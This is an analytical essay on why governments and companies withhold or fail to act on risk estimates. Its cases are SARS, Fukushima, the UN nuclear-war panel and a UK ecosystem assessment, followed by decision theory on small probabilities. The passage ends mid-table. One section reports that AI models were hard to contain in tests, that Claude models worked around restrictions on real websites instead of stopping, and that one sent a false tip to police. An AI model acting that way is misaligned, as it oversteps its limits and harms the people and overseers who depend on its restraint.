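In November 2002 health officials in China's Guangdong province told Beijing about a cluster of unusual pneumonia cases. China did not report the outbreak to the World Health Organization (WHO) until early February 2003, and it kept WHO teams out of Guangdong until April. By then an infected doctor had spent one night in a Hong Kong hotel and passed the disease, SARS, to at least 16 people, some of them foreign travellers. SARS had killed more than 800 people by June, according to Resources for the Future's *The right combination of carrots and sticks*.

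Malani and Laxminarayan (2007), in *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks*, modelled the decision such a government faces. If it reports an outbreak, WHO sends medical help, which makes a national epidemic less likely. But its trading partners also restrict trade and travel to protect themselves. Let S be what these sanctions cost the country and y what an epidemic would cost it. Let p(0) be the chance of an epidemic without help and p(c) the chance with help. The country reports only if

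S ≤ [p(0) − p(c)] × y

Suppose an epidemic would cost a country $1 billion, and reporting the outbreak would bring help that cut the epidemic's probability from 50% to 20%. The help is then worth $300 million to the country, so its government keeps quiet if it expects to lose more than that in trade. The government's calculation leaves out losses abroad. If the epidemic would also cost other countries $5 billion, a report would save them $1.5 billion on average, but a government that expected to lose $400 million to sanctions would still not report the outbreak.

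When Peru reported an outbreak of cholera in 1991, its neighbours immediately banned Peruvian food. The country lost $790 million in food sales and tourism, far more than the epidemic cost it in illness and lost work.

Trading partners cannot solve the problem by promising to be lenient, because the government knows before it reports an outbreak that they will want to protect themselves once they hear of it. The model also implies that a country that would hide an outbreak has no reason to look for one, so the cost of disclosure can cause underexamination too. This assumes that the country cannot control an outbreak without help. A government with good hospitals and laboratories might keep looking and secretly deal with any outbreak it found.

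Harsher sanctions after a report therefore discourage reporting, but sanctions on countries that have reported nothing can encourage it, because those countries can no longer avoid sanctions by staying silent. In 2005, for instance, Vietnam banned poultry from 16 countries as a precaution against bird flu. The table continues the invented example, in which help is worth $300 million.

| Situation | Sanctions after a report | Sanctions without a report | Extra cost of reporting | Does the country report? |
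|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partners wait for a report | $400 million | 0 | $400 million | No |
| Partners also act on suspicion | $400 million | $150 million | $250 million | Yes |
| Partners act on suspicion, and tests improve | $450 million | $100 million | $350 million | No |

The bottom row shows the model's least expected result, that a more accurate test can discourage countries from reporting outbreaks. It makes a report more convincing, so partners react to it more strongly. It also makes silence more reassuring, so partners relax their precautions against countries that report nothing. Malani and Laxminarayan present this only as a possibility. The published version, *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2011), adds that informal sources of information about outbreaks are less likely to discourage disclosure.

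Their 2007 paper also suggests that WHO could audit countries' surveillance. If an audit could reliably reveal a country's risk, the safest countries would volunteer to escape restrictions based on the average. Partners would then assume the rest were riskier, so the next safest would volunteer, and eventually only the most dangerous would refuse.

Some evidence suggests that governments respond to these incentives. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) examined meningitis reports from 54 African countries. After an outbreak among pilgrims to Mecca in 1987, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to have a vaccination that many could not afford, and its officials reportedly focused on travellers from countries with meningitis. The share of countries reporting any cases then fell by 5 percentage points a year compared with the earlier trend. From 1996, an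 international group supplied subsidised vaccine to countries that reported enough cases, and the share rose by about 6 points a year.

The rise is better supported than the fall. When the researchers used measles reports as a control, the fall shrank to 3.4 points a year and became hard to distinguish from chance, but the rise held up. WHO standardised its reporting methods when the vaccine scheme began, which could explain part of the rise. But the researchers expected the new methods to matter more inside Africa's "meningitis belt", and reporting changed most outside it, where countries could more plausibly claim to have no cases.

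Governments sometimes report alarming findings promptly even though doing so can bring sanctions. In November 2021 South Africa announced the Omicron variant of the Covid-19 virus within days of its scientists identifying it. Many countries promptly banned flights from southern Africa, and South Africa's foreign ministry complained that they were punishing the country for being good at sequencing viruses.

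### The tsunami estimate at Fukushima

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) designed its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant for a tsunami of 3.1 m, the height of one that had crossed the Pacific from Chile in 1960. In 2002 it raised the figure to between 5.4 and 5.7 m, using a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers. That year a government research body concluded that an earthquake of magnitude 8.2 could happen anywhere along the trench off Japan's Pacific coast, including the stretch off Fukushima, where nobody had recorded a large tsunami.

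TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013) reports that between March and July 2008, staff calculated that an earthquake could cause a tsunami up to 15.7 m high at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The first four reactors stood on ground only 10 m above sea level. The company estimated that a sea wall would cost tens of billions of yen. It then decided that it could not verify the calculation and asked the Society of Civil Engineers to review the assumptions. In August 2010, it set up a working group on tsunami defences because the employee coordinating the issue feared that waiting for the review would cause more delay.

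In June 2008 a senior TEPCO manager, Sakae Muto, saw results showing that a tsunami could endanger the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, but the company did not present them to the nuclear regulator until 7 March 2011, according to Asahi Shimbun's *TEPCO knew of tsunami danger in 2008*. Four days later a tsunami flooded the plant, and three reactors melted down.

The regulator already knew something about the danger. TEPCO's *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources* (2011) lists a 2009 briefing about the Jogan tsunami, which struck north-eastern Japan in 869. But the regulator did not have TEPCO's own worst estimate for this plant. After the accident, an official at the regulator said that government panels should have reviewed even tentative results.

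TEPCO replied that it had not published the figures because they rested on several assumptions and were uncertain. A spokesman also said the company had assumed severe conditions "without reasonable wave source models", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions*. The estimate was uncertain, but TEPCO had presented another trial analysis, based on a method still under development, at an international conference in 2006, so uncertainty alone had not always stopped it from presenting results.

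In 2013 TEPCO gave a less flattering explanation. Its staff had believed that if they announced a new risk, regulators and local communities would demand excessive measures and might force a long shutdown. They also worried about a lawsuit that sought to cancel the plant's permit. TEPCO wrote this when it needed to show remorse, and it described general attitudes rather than one decision in 2008. Still, companies rarely invent motives that make them look worse, so this is fairly strong evidence.

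Japanese courts have disagreed about how much the managers should have foreseen. In July 2022 a Tokyo court held former executives liable to shareholders after finding the government's earthquake assessment "scientifically credible". JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* reports that a higher court later overturned that ruling. In March 2025 the Supreme Court finalized the acquittal of Muto and another executive on criminal charges and held that nobody could have foreseen a tsunami of that size, according to Newsday.

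An estimate can be worth showing to a regulator even if it is too weak to convict someone for ignoring it. TEPCO later acknowledged that modest measures, such as waterproofing the battery rooms or preparing back-up power, might have prevented the worst of the Fukushima accident. A regulator with the 15.7 m tsunami estimate could have asked about those measures before deciding whether the company needed a sea wall.

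### Britain's vote against a study of nuclear war

Governments can also try to avoid an unwelcome finding by opposing the study that might produce it. In 2024 Ireland and New Zealand proposed that the United Nations appoint 21 experts to examine the effects of a nuclear war. A General Assembly committee approved the panel on 1 November by 144 votes to 3, with 30 abstentions. The full Assembly confirmed the decision on 24 December by 136 to 3, with 29 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* (2024). France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against both times. China was the only nuclear-armed state to vote in favour.

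Britain said it voted against a UN panel on nuclear war because the consequences were already known. "We don't need an independent scientific panel to tell us that," a Foreign Office spokesperson said, according to The Guardian's *UK says it voted against UN nuclear war panel*. In the UK government's *The devastating consequences of a nuclear war are already clear*, Britain's ambassador pointed out that countries had acknowledged the devastation in the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

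People know that a nuclear war would be devastating, but not how devastating. The treaty came 15 years before the first estimates of nuclear winter, and the last comparable UN study appeared in 1988. The US National Academies found in 2025 that scientists still know little about how modern cities would burn. A country deciding how much food to store needs to know whether its harvests would shrink by a tenth or fail altogether. Patricia Lewis of the think tank Chatham House also objected that, although British officials probably knew the facts, many other governments and most of the public did not.

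Nuclear deterrence may have given the three governments another motive. Diaz-Maurin's *UN to conduct new study of the broad impacts of nuclear war* (2024) reports that Christopher Yeaw, who works at a research institute sponsored by US Strategic Command, told the National Academies that America should not look "self-deterred" by environmental damage. This is weak evidence about Britain, because Yeaw was speaking about American policy and the United States abstained in the committee. The campaign group Scientists for Global Responsibility, citing unnamed sources, alleged in *Stop hobbling UN research on nuclear war impacts, scientists tell UK government* (2024) that British officials had urged other NATO members to vote no.

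The British government could also reasonably suspect that some supporters wanted the study for political reasons. The climatologist Alan Robock told Diaz-Maurin that he expected the report to bring more countries into the nuclear weapons ban treaty, which Britain rejects. That suspicion would justify insisting on a balanced panel, but not opposing the panel altogether. The opposition failed, and the panel held a public consultation in April 2026.

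### The delayed assessment of ecosystem collapse

On 20 January 2026 the British government published an assessment of how the collapse of ecosystems abroad could threaten the country's security. The Oxford Scientist's *Biodiversity loss poses national security threat, new government report finds* reports that the government had planned to release the assessment in October 2025, before the COP30 climate conference, but published it only after Ruth Chambers of the environmental group Green Alliance made a freedom-of-information request.

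The reason for the delay is less certain. Press reports claimed that officials held the assessment back because it was "too negative", and The Times reported that a fuller version warned of mass migration and nuclear war. *We Need to Talk About Ecosystem Collapse*, a commentary from the defence think tank RUSI, says that the prime minister's office "reportedly" delayed the assessment. These accounts may well be right, but nobody has published a document that records the motive. Governments also delay reports for routine reasons, such as disagreements between departments.

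The UK government's *Global biodiversity loss, ecosystem collapse and national security* (2026) is alarming even in its published form, so any cuts officials made to hide the danger were not very thorough. It states with high confidence that every critical ecosystem is on a path to collapse. It also gives a "realistic possibility" (roughly 40 to 50%) that some, such as coral reefs in South East Asia, will start to collapse from 2030, though with low confidence in the timing. The published text also covers migration, conflict and military escalation.

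There was a good reason to hesitate over publishing the assessment, because a reader cannot easily tell whether "highly likely" means highly likely in the real world or only in the worst case. The assessment states that it is not a scientific report and that it examines a reasonable worst case, as the national risk register does, yet many of its judgments read like ordinary forecasts. Officials could have fixed this with a page of explanation. Instead, the assessment was withheld, and the delay meant that delegates to COP30 could not use it.

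### What AI companies publish and what their staff say

AI companies publish far more about the dangers of their products than TEPCO did, but some of their staff think they still understate those dangers to the public. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction. He accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. By early October David Robinson had left OpenAI and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

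Robinson had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, so he was unusually well placed to know what they omitted. But his criticism of the company's culture does not by itself show underreporting, because a company with a broken culture can still publish an accurate report.

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

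As with Evan Hubinger's estimate, the public reports and the private fears can both be honest if they concern different models, but the public still knows less than the staff. Companies could narrow this gap by publishing test results for their most capable model at fixed intervals, whether or not they plan to sell it.

Anthropic has also disclosed embarrassing findings about its own models. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

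In July, a Claude model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times. A delay like this can mean that a company failed to notice a problem or that it noticed and kept quiet. Outsiders could tell which if every incident report gave both the date the problem happened and the date staff found it.

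A company may understate danger because it fears losing customers or facing new rules. It can also have commercial reasons to overstate danger, which can serve as marketing, as sceptics suspect, and can invite strict rules that a large company can afford more easily than a small rival can. The false tip is hard to explain as advertising, since the police website marked it as spam and Anthropic's staff missed it for weeks. But a reputation for candour is also worth money, and a company may confess early because it expects a leak. Readers can give more weight to a disclosure that names a specific failure than to a general warning about how powerful AI will become.

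### When withholding is defensible

Sociologists who study disasters, notably Enrico Quarantelli, have found that mass panic, which officials often say bad news would cause, is rare, and that people more often help each other or carry on as normal. But alarm can still lead to deaths. The criminal case against TEPCO's executives concerned 44 elderly patients who died during or after forced evacuations. Anyone who withholds a warning to prevent panic should therefore be able to say what harmful thing people would do if warned, and why it would be worse than what they will do without the information.

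An investigation committee set up by the Japanese government found that after the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, officials released radiation measurements late and in fragments, and the Nuclear Safety Commission did not publish its assessments of them until 25 March. A computer system could have predicted the direction in which radioactive material would spread, even without data on how much had escaped. Nobody used it to guide the evacuation, so mayors had to choose routes without knowing where the material was heading. The committee blamed poor planning and a lack of concern for residents more than fear of causing panic.

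The second defence is that early warnings are often wrong. Suppose a company has ten tentative findings, each with a 10% chance of being correct. If it announces them all, about nine will be false alarms, and the public may stop listening, as NASA feared after its warning about Arctic ozone. If it announces none, it will hide one real danger on average. It can avoid both outcomes by giving all ten findings and their assumptions to a regulator in confidence, and agreeing on a deadline for publishing or dropping each one. An organisation that uses this defence should also hold back reassuring results that are equally tentative.

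The third defence, that the information could help an attacker, justifies the most secrecy, but it applies to fewer facts than officials tend to claim. In 2011 two research teams altered bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board first recommended that journals publish the conclusions without the methods, then reversed itself in March 2012 after seeing revised papers. Withholding the methods was difficult partly because the government had no practical way to share them with legitimate researchers while keeping them from everyone else.

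Details that would help an attacker are worth withholding only if the attacker could not easily get them elsewhere, and someone without a stake in the project should review what is withheld. TEPCO's estimate of the tsunami's height could not have helped anyone cause a tsunami. A saboteur might have learned from it that flooding would disable the plant, but that was a reason to keep only the wiring diagrams secret.

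### Whether disclosure rules and whistleblower protection work

When SARS appeared, the International Health Regulations required countries to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so China had no duty under them to report the new disease. Governments widened the rules in 2005 to cover any event that might become an international emergency. On 31 December 2019 WHO's office in China learned of pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a notice on the city health commission's website rather than from a formal report by the national government. The news still reached WHO much faster than in 2003.

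A legal duty to report does little about the losses that make governments reluctant to do so. *Concealing Disease*, a study of how quickly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014, found evidence that unwillingness to report contributes to delays, a cause that policies to improve surveillance largely do not address. The meningitis scheme is more encouraging because it gave countries vaccine they wanted in return for a report. But vaccine is an easy reward to offer, and there is no equally obvious reward for a company that reports a flaw in its own reactor or AI model.

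Duties also need deadlines. In September 2006 Japan revised its earthquake guidelines and told nuclear companies to recheck their plants, with the tsunami risk to be covered in a final report. TEPCO submitted an interim report in March 2008 that left tsunamis for later, and it still had not submitted the final report when the tsunami struck three years later. Freedom-of-information laws, for their part, only help people who know what to ask for. Chambers knew that the ecosystem assessment existed, but nobody outside TEPCO could have requested a calculation they had never heard of.

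Employees often know what their company is hiding. In 2000 Kei Sugaoka, an inspector who had worked at Fukushima Daiichi for General Electric, told the Japanese regulator that TEPCO was hiding a cracked component. The regulator gave his name to the company and told it to inspect its own reactors. When the falsified records became public in 2002, TEPCO's president resigned and the company had to shut down 17 reactors for checks. Sugaoka's disclosure eventually worked, but it also showed TEPCO's managers how damaging an admission could be, which may help explain their silence in 2008.

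The best statistics on whistleblowers come from studies of corporate fraud. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the employees who exposed a fraud and were named, 82% said they had lost their jobs, left under pressure or had their duties changed. Yet employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries, probably because American law gives people who reveal fraud against the government a share of the money recovered, and the government pays for much of the country's health care.

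This suggests that rewards encourage disclosure, although health care differs from other industries in more than its rewards. It is also easier to prove that a hospital billed for treatment it never gave than that a company's estimate of a catastrophe is too low. A court can order the hospital to repay the money, but no money can be recovered for a disaster that has not happened.

Some AI staff have had a financial reason to stay silent. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after Vox reported it. In 2025 California passed a law that protects certain employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks, and requires the developers to report serious safety incidents to the state. It is too early to know how well the law works. A rise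 in reports would not show that it is working, because it could mean more candour or more incidents. A better test would be to count how many of the incidents revealed in other ways, such as through leaks or complaints from outsiders, the companies had already reported.

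## Why a believed estimate may still not lead to action

Someone who can act on a frank estimate may believe it and still do nothing. Suppose a health minister accepts that there is a 10% chance of a severe pandemic in the next 20 years. The pandemic would cost the country £500 billion, and a £5 billion programme would halve the chance of it. On average the programme would save £25 billion, but she leaves it out of the budget. She is underresponding to the risk rather than underestimating it, since she would still say 10% if asked. Her budget would make sense only if she put the risk below 2%, because halving a 2% risk would save £5 billion, which is what the programme costs.

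But if the programme cost £30 billion, she could believe the 10% estimate and still be right to reject the programme. A researcher who thinks her own field has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe may stay in her job because she expects a less careful person to replace her. She might be wrong about the effect of leaving, but that would not mean she had underestimated the risk.

### Insurance against rare losses

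Psychologists have studied choices like the minister's by offering people insurance. In *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe a game in which players managed an imaginary farm and could insure it against five hazards. Each policy cost $500 and each hazard had an expected loss of $495, so the hazards differed only in the probability and size of the loss.

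| Chance of the loss | Size of the loss | Players who insured |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $247,500 | 33% |
| 1% | $49,500 | 45% |
| 5% | $9,900 | 52% |
| 10% | $4,950 | 49% |
| 25% | $1,980 | 73% |

Only a third of players insured against the largest loss, even though it would have meant losing the farm. Traditional economic theory predicts that people will prefer to insure against large, unlikely losses, because they can absorb small ones themselves. *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977), the original paper on these experiments, offered two explanations. A loss ten times as large may feel less than ten times as bad, or people may refuse to protect themselves against anything below some threshold of probability.

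Ignoring risks below some threshold of probability would save effort. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985) argue in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* that people have a "finite reservoir of concern" and could not live productively if they worried about every unlikely danger. But they also found that people treat insurance as an investment and like policies that pay out often, which could produce the same pattern without any threshold. Since a third of the players did insure against the rarest loss, any thresholds must differ from person to person.

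*The impact of regret and worry on the threshold level of concern* (Robinson and Botzen, 2018) looked for each person's threshold, the probability below which they would pay nothing for flood insurance, among 1,041 Dutch homeowners. The homeowners imagined a house at risk of a flood causing €60,000 in damage and named the most they would pay for insurance at nine probabilities, starting at 1 in 10,000. Of those left after excluding the 59 who never wanted insurance, 79.7% would pay something even at 1 in 10,000. People who worried about floods, or expected to regret being uninsured, tended to have lower thresholds. Education and income made no difference.

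Most of these homeowners therefore didn't treat a 1-in-10,000 risk as zero. However, the researchers had drawn their attention to the risk and counted any payment, even one too small to buy a real policy. Without that prompt, a busy minister may never consider what protection is worth.

Other experiments contradict the farm game. Theil, in *To Insure or not to Insure?*, gave 118 students in Vienna a similar set of choices but stated each probability as a number of losses per thousand. 59.8% insured against the rarest and largest loss, and only 28.2% against the most common and smallest. Theil concluded that the earlier preference for insuring against common, small losses was produced by the design of the experiments, one version of which used coloured balls in urns and points instead of money. Jaspersen, Ragin and Sydnor, in *Predicting Insurance Demand from Risk Attitudes*, tested 17 models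 that predict insurance choices from people's general attitudes to risk. In a sample of 1,730 people, the models often did worse than random guesses.

Evidence from outside the laboratory fits the threshold idea but doesn't prove it. Few Americans bought flood insurance even when the government heavily subsidised it. Most homeowners in one large survey expected no government aid, which counts against the explanation that people went uninsured because they expected a rescue. The survey also found widespread ignorance about what insurance was available and how likely a disaster was, so many homeowners were not knowingly ignoring a risk.

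### How people can both ignore and exaggerate small probabilities

The best-known theory of risky choice seems to contradict the idea of a threshold. Tversky and Kahneman (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, found that people generally give low probabilities too much weight, which may help explain why they buy both insurance and lottery tickets. In 1992 the two psychologists published a formula for the weight w that a typical person gives to a probability p:

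w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Tversky and Kahneman estimated γ, which measures how much people distort probabilities, at 0.69 for losses. At that value, a person treats a 1% chance of a loss as if it were about 4%, and a 0.1% chance as if it were about 0.8%. The exaggeration grows as the probability shrinks, so a one-in-a-million risk would get about 70 times its proper weight. Experiments with ordinary gambles can't support that last figure. According to *Rediscovering Risk*, "all bets are off" when probabilities get close to zero.

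Both findings can be true if people first decide which risks deserve attention and then exaggerate those risks. *Flood insurance demand and probability weighting* reports that, in a sample of 1,041 Dutch homeowners, people either significantly overweight very low flood probabilities or neglect them. Suppose 70 of 100 homeowners ignore a 0.1% risk and the other 30 treat it as 1%. The average weight across all 100 is 0.3%, three times the true probability, although most of them act as if the risk were zero. A researcher who reports only the average would therefore conclude that people worry too much, even though an insurer who counts policies would conclude the opposite.

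People can also give less weight to a risk they have read about after years without a disaster. For example, a minister might read a report that puts the risk at 0.1%, then take it less seriously after several years in which nothing happens.

### How the choice of period changes the response

A risk of 0.1% a year is about 9.5% over a century (1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 0.095). An official who ignores anything below 1% would dismiss the yearly figure but take the figure for the century seriously. She would also dismiss the risk over a five-year term of office, which is about 0.5%.

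Slovic and his colleagues tried this kind of reframing on seat belts, which few American drivers wore in the 1970s. They told one group of volunteers that a single car trip has about a 1-in-3.5-million chance of ending in a fatal accident. They told another that a lifetime of 40,000 trips carries about a 1% chance of death and a 33% chance of a disabling injury. In the lifetime group, 39% expected to wear seat belts more often, while only 10% of the single-trip group expected any change. But the study had only 79 participants, and the framing may explain only part of the difference, because the single-trip group also read an argument that belts were unnecessary and the lifetime group read one that they were important.

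*Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) tested whether people are more likely to protect themselves against a risk when its probability is stated over a longer period. In most of the experiments, people decided in each of 15 rounds whether to insure a house against floods. Some read that the chance of a flood was 1% a year, and others that it was 26% over 30 years, which is the same risk. In the first four experiments, the 30-year figure raised the share who chose protection by 6 to 15 percentage points, and the effect mostly persisted over the rounds. The effect was weakest among people from flood-prone counties, who already bought more insurance.

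Stating a risk over a longer period helps only up to a point. When Chaudhry and colleagues stated the same probabilities over 200 years instead of 10, each extra percentage point of risk persuaded only half as many people to insure. This weaker response was partly sensible, because a 10% chance over 200 years is a much smaller yearly risk than a 10% chance over 10 years. The result also suggests that a warning about the next two centuries would prompt less action than its high probability might lead us to expect.

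Both the risk and the cost of protection add up over time, so a longer period doesn't make protection better value. If a defence costs £1 million a year, the official should compare the 9.5% risk over a century with a cost of £100 million. Reframing the risk is useful when someone has dismissed a danger without making any comparison.

### Who pays and who benefits

A government can do too little about a risk even if all its officials handle probabilities perfectly. Suppose a $1 billion vaccine programme would save the world $20 billion on average, spread evenly over 50 years. A country that received 1% of the benefits would gain $200 million. If its government counts only what arrives during a five-year term, the gain falls to $20 million, and the government turns down a programme worth 20 times its cost. A hundred such countries could fund the programme by paying $10 million each, but each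 would do better if the others paid. They can't make a similar deal with people not yet born, who would also benefit.

Politicians who believe an estimate may still have little electoral reason to act on it. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. The paper estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage.

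Successful prevention can also look unnecessary afterwards, which is known as the preparedness paradox. Before 2000, programmers around the world corrected software that stored only the last two digits of the year. Few important systems failed on 1 January, and many people decided that the warnings had been exaggerated. They had some reason to think so, since countries that had spent much less on these corrections also had few serious failures.

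If nothing happens after a prevention programme, that is only weak evidence about whether the danger was real. Suppose an official thinks a danger is equally likely to be real or a false alarm, and pays for a programme with a 90% chance of preventing the disaster if the danger is real. If no disaster happens, she should lower her probability that the danger was real only from 50% to 47%. Voters who forget the programme, and assume that a real danger would certainly have led to disaster, will lower theirs to zero.

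The paradox applies only to dangers that somebody has acted against, so it can explain why support for a successful programme fades but not why nobody started one. It is also weaker where people can see what happens without protection, as when measles returns to places where vaccination rates have fallen. And since a wasteful programme may also be followed by no disaster, a programme's defenders can't use the absence of a disaster as evidence that it worked.

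The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (2016) calls the neglect of rare catastrophes "the tragedy of the uncommons". In the tragedy of the commons, fishermen overfish a lake they share, but they can watch the catch decline and agree on limits. A society can't learn this way from a catastrophe that has never happened and might destroy it the first time. Wiener names three causes of neglect. People have no examples to remember, they become numb to enormous death tolls, and the threat of punishment doesn't deter them because the catastrophe might destroy the courts and anyone who could be sued.

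Wiener concludes that experts will often worry more than the public about catastrophic risks, which reverses the usual pattern. He thinks the inability to learn from experience justifies precaution better than uncertainty does. But he doesn't recommend every precaution, because a defence against one catastrophe can make another more likely, as nuclear rockets kept ready for use against asteroids might.

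His account of numbness is plausible but harder to apply to officials. Quist's *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?* summarises a book by the journalist Bryan Walsh, which cites research showing that sympathy can start to fade when people see two victims instead of one. But a finance minister doesn't need to feel sympathy for anyone in particular to approve a flood barrier if her department compares costs with lives saved.

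### What policymakers say stops them

*Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) reports interviews with 16 people who work on AI or biotechnology policy about what hinders action on catastrophic risk. The interviews took place between late 2019 and 2020, and the interviewees included civil servants from the UK government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission, as well as people from companies and campaign groups.

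The first theme was scepticism about whether existing institutions could cope, rather than about the dangers themselves. In late 2019, shortly before Covid-19 appeared, a senior government adviser feared that the world would take pandemic preparation seriously only after a disaster, as the United States had done with terrorism after September 2001.

The second theme was the political and financial pressure on decision-makers. One interviewee said that governments would always put their own citizens first in a crisis, whatever agreements they had signed. Another said that officials at international bodies respond to instructions from member states, the day's news and rival agencies' budgets. A former government researcher gave a simpler explanation, that lawmakers are like "single parents with three jobs" who have no time for anything but the next task.

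Nathan and Hyams distinguish dangers that drop off the agenda almost by accident, because nobody has the time or the right vocabulary, from those that stay neglected because acting would conflict with elections, economic competition or military rivalry. An individual official can put the first kind back on the agenda, but a well-written memo probably won't be enough to get action on the second.

The third theme, influence, gives examples of the easier kind. A health official who asks the treasury for "preparedness" money may fail because the treasury has no standard definition of preparedness and wants to know the return. One interviewee thought the phrase "global catastrophic risk" scared senior leaders, and suggested "tail end risk mitigation" instead. Another described helping a congressional aide change a few words in a directive, which secured significant funding for ethics research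 even though the member of Congress the aide worked for didn't really understand or care about the subject.

The fourth theme was hope for action outside government, by scientists, companies, insurers and investors. Nobody spontaneously proposed new institutions to represent future generations, though academics often recommend them.

Only sixteen people took part, and some were chosen through personal contacts, so their answers can't show how common these views are. Officials may also blame incentives rather than their own decisions. But the answers are evidence that institutions underrespond, because these people accepted that the dangers were real and still expected their institutions to react too late.

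### The case for ignoring very small probabilities

Many warnings about catastrophes involve probabilities far smaller than the minister's 10%. Some philosophers think it is rational to ignore such probabilities and treat them as zero if they are small enough, however large the stakes.

In the 18th century the French naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring any probability below 1 in 10,000. He chose that threshold because it was roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, which such men don't worry about.

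The modern argument often starts from a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, which Yudkowsky devised and Bostrom developed in 2009. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a magical reward. You give him a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of telling the truth. He then promises a reward worth ten quadrillion times as much as the wallet, so the expected value of handing it over is ten wallets. If you lower your probability, he raises his offer. Unless your probability falls as fast as his promises grow, handing over the wallet has a higher expected value than keeping it.

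Most people think paying would be absurd. *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), by the philosopher Bradley Monton, argues that such cases would leave people who follow expected value needlessly poor, so they should treat very small probabilities as zero. His own threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion. One of his reasons is that each person lives only once. A casino can rely on averages because it takes millions of bets, but a person who keeps betting on one-in-a-quadrillion events will almost certainly die without winning.

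Others avoid the mugging by putting an upper limit on how good or bad an outcome can be, so the stranger can't keep raising his offer. But if the limit is low enough to stop the mugging, the deaths of eight billion people might count as hardly worse than the deaths of four billion.

### Objections to a threshold

Any particular threshold for ignoring small probabilities looks arbitrary. Buffon's is 200 billion times as high as Monton's, and Monton accepts that it can vary from person to person. A threshold also lets a trivial difference in probability decide whether a risk counts at all. Under Buffon's rule, a 1-in-9,999 chance of killing everyone counts as about 830,000 expected deaths, while a 1-in-10,001 chance counts as zero.

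The result also depends on how people divide up events. Suppose 200 pathogens each have a 1-in-20,000 chance of causing a devastating pandemic. An official who applies Buffon's threshold to each pathogen ignores all 200, although their combined risk is about 1%. She could apply it to pandemics as a group, but then someone could ask why she doesn't group pandemics with wars and famines. The same problem arises with time. A 1-in-87,000 risk of extinction each year is below Buffon's threshold, but over a century it comes to more than 1 in 1,000.

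Small contributions also add up. Suppose a million donors could each reduce the risk of a catastrophe by one in a billion. Together they would reduce it by one in a thousand, but if each ignores such a small effect, nobody gives. The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs argued in 2016, for similar reasons, that it is irrational to neglect small probabilities.

These objections are much weaker against a threshold as low as Monton's. It would take about 20 trillion separate pathogens, each just below his threshold, to produce a 1% risk. The practical problem arises when people apply the argument against Pascal's mugger to probabilities like 1 in 10,000, where real hazards do add up.

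Rejecting every threshold also has strange consequences. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then for a slightly smaller chance of a hundred years, and so on. Each swap looks like an improvement, but after 50,000 of them the person has less than one chance in 10^21 of living beyond today. Accepting every swap is reckless, but stopping means refusing a vastly better prize because of a tiny extra risk. The only other option is to deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. So the strangeness of a threshold isn't enough to refute it, because every alternative has some strange consequence.

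### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman described conditions under which the least likely outcomes outweigh all the others. His result, the dismal theorem, concerns how much people should give up today to leave a little more to the future.

An extra dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. In a common model, its value is proportional to C^(−η), where C is consumption (what people have to live on) and η measures how quickly the value rises as people get poorer. If η is 2, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to people whose consumption has fallen to a tenth of what it was. The table shows this value multiplied by the probability of each fall in consumption, for two invented sets of probabilities.

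| Future consumption | Value of an extra dollar | If each row is 10 times less likely | Contribution | If each row is 1,000 times less likely | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 of today's | 100 | 1% | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 1/100 | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 0.001% | 0.1 |
| 1/1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 0.000001% | 0.01 |

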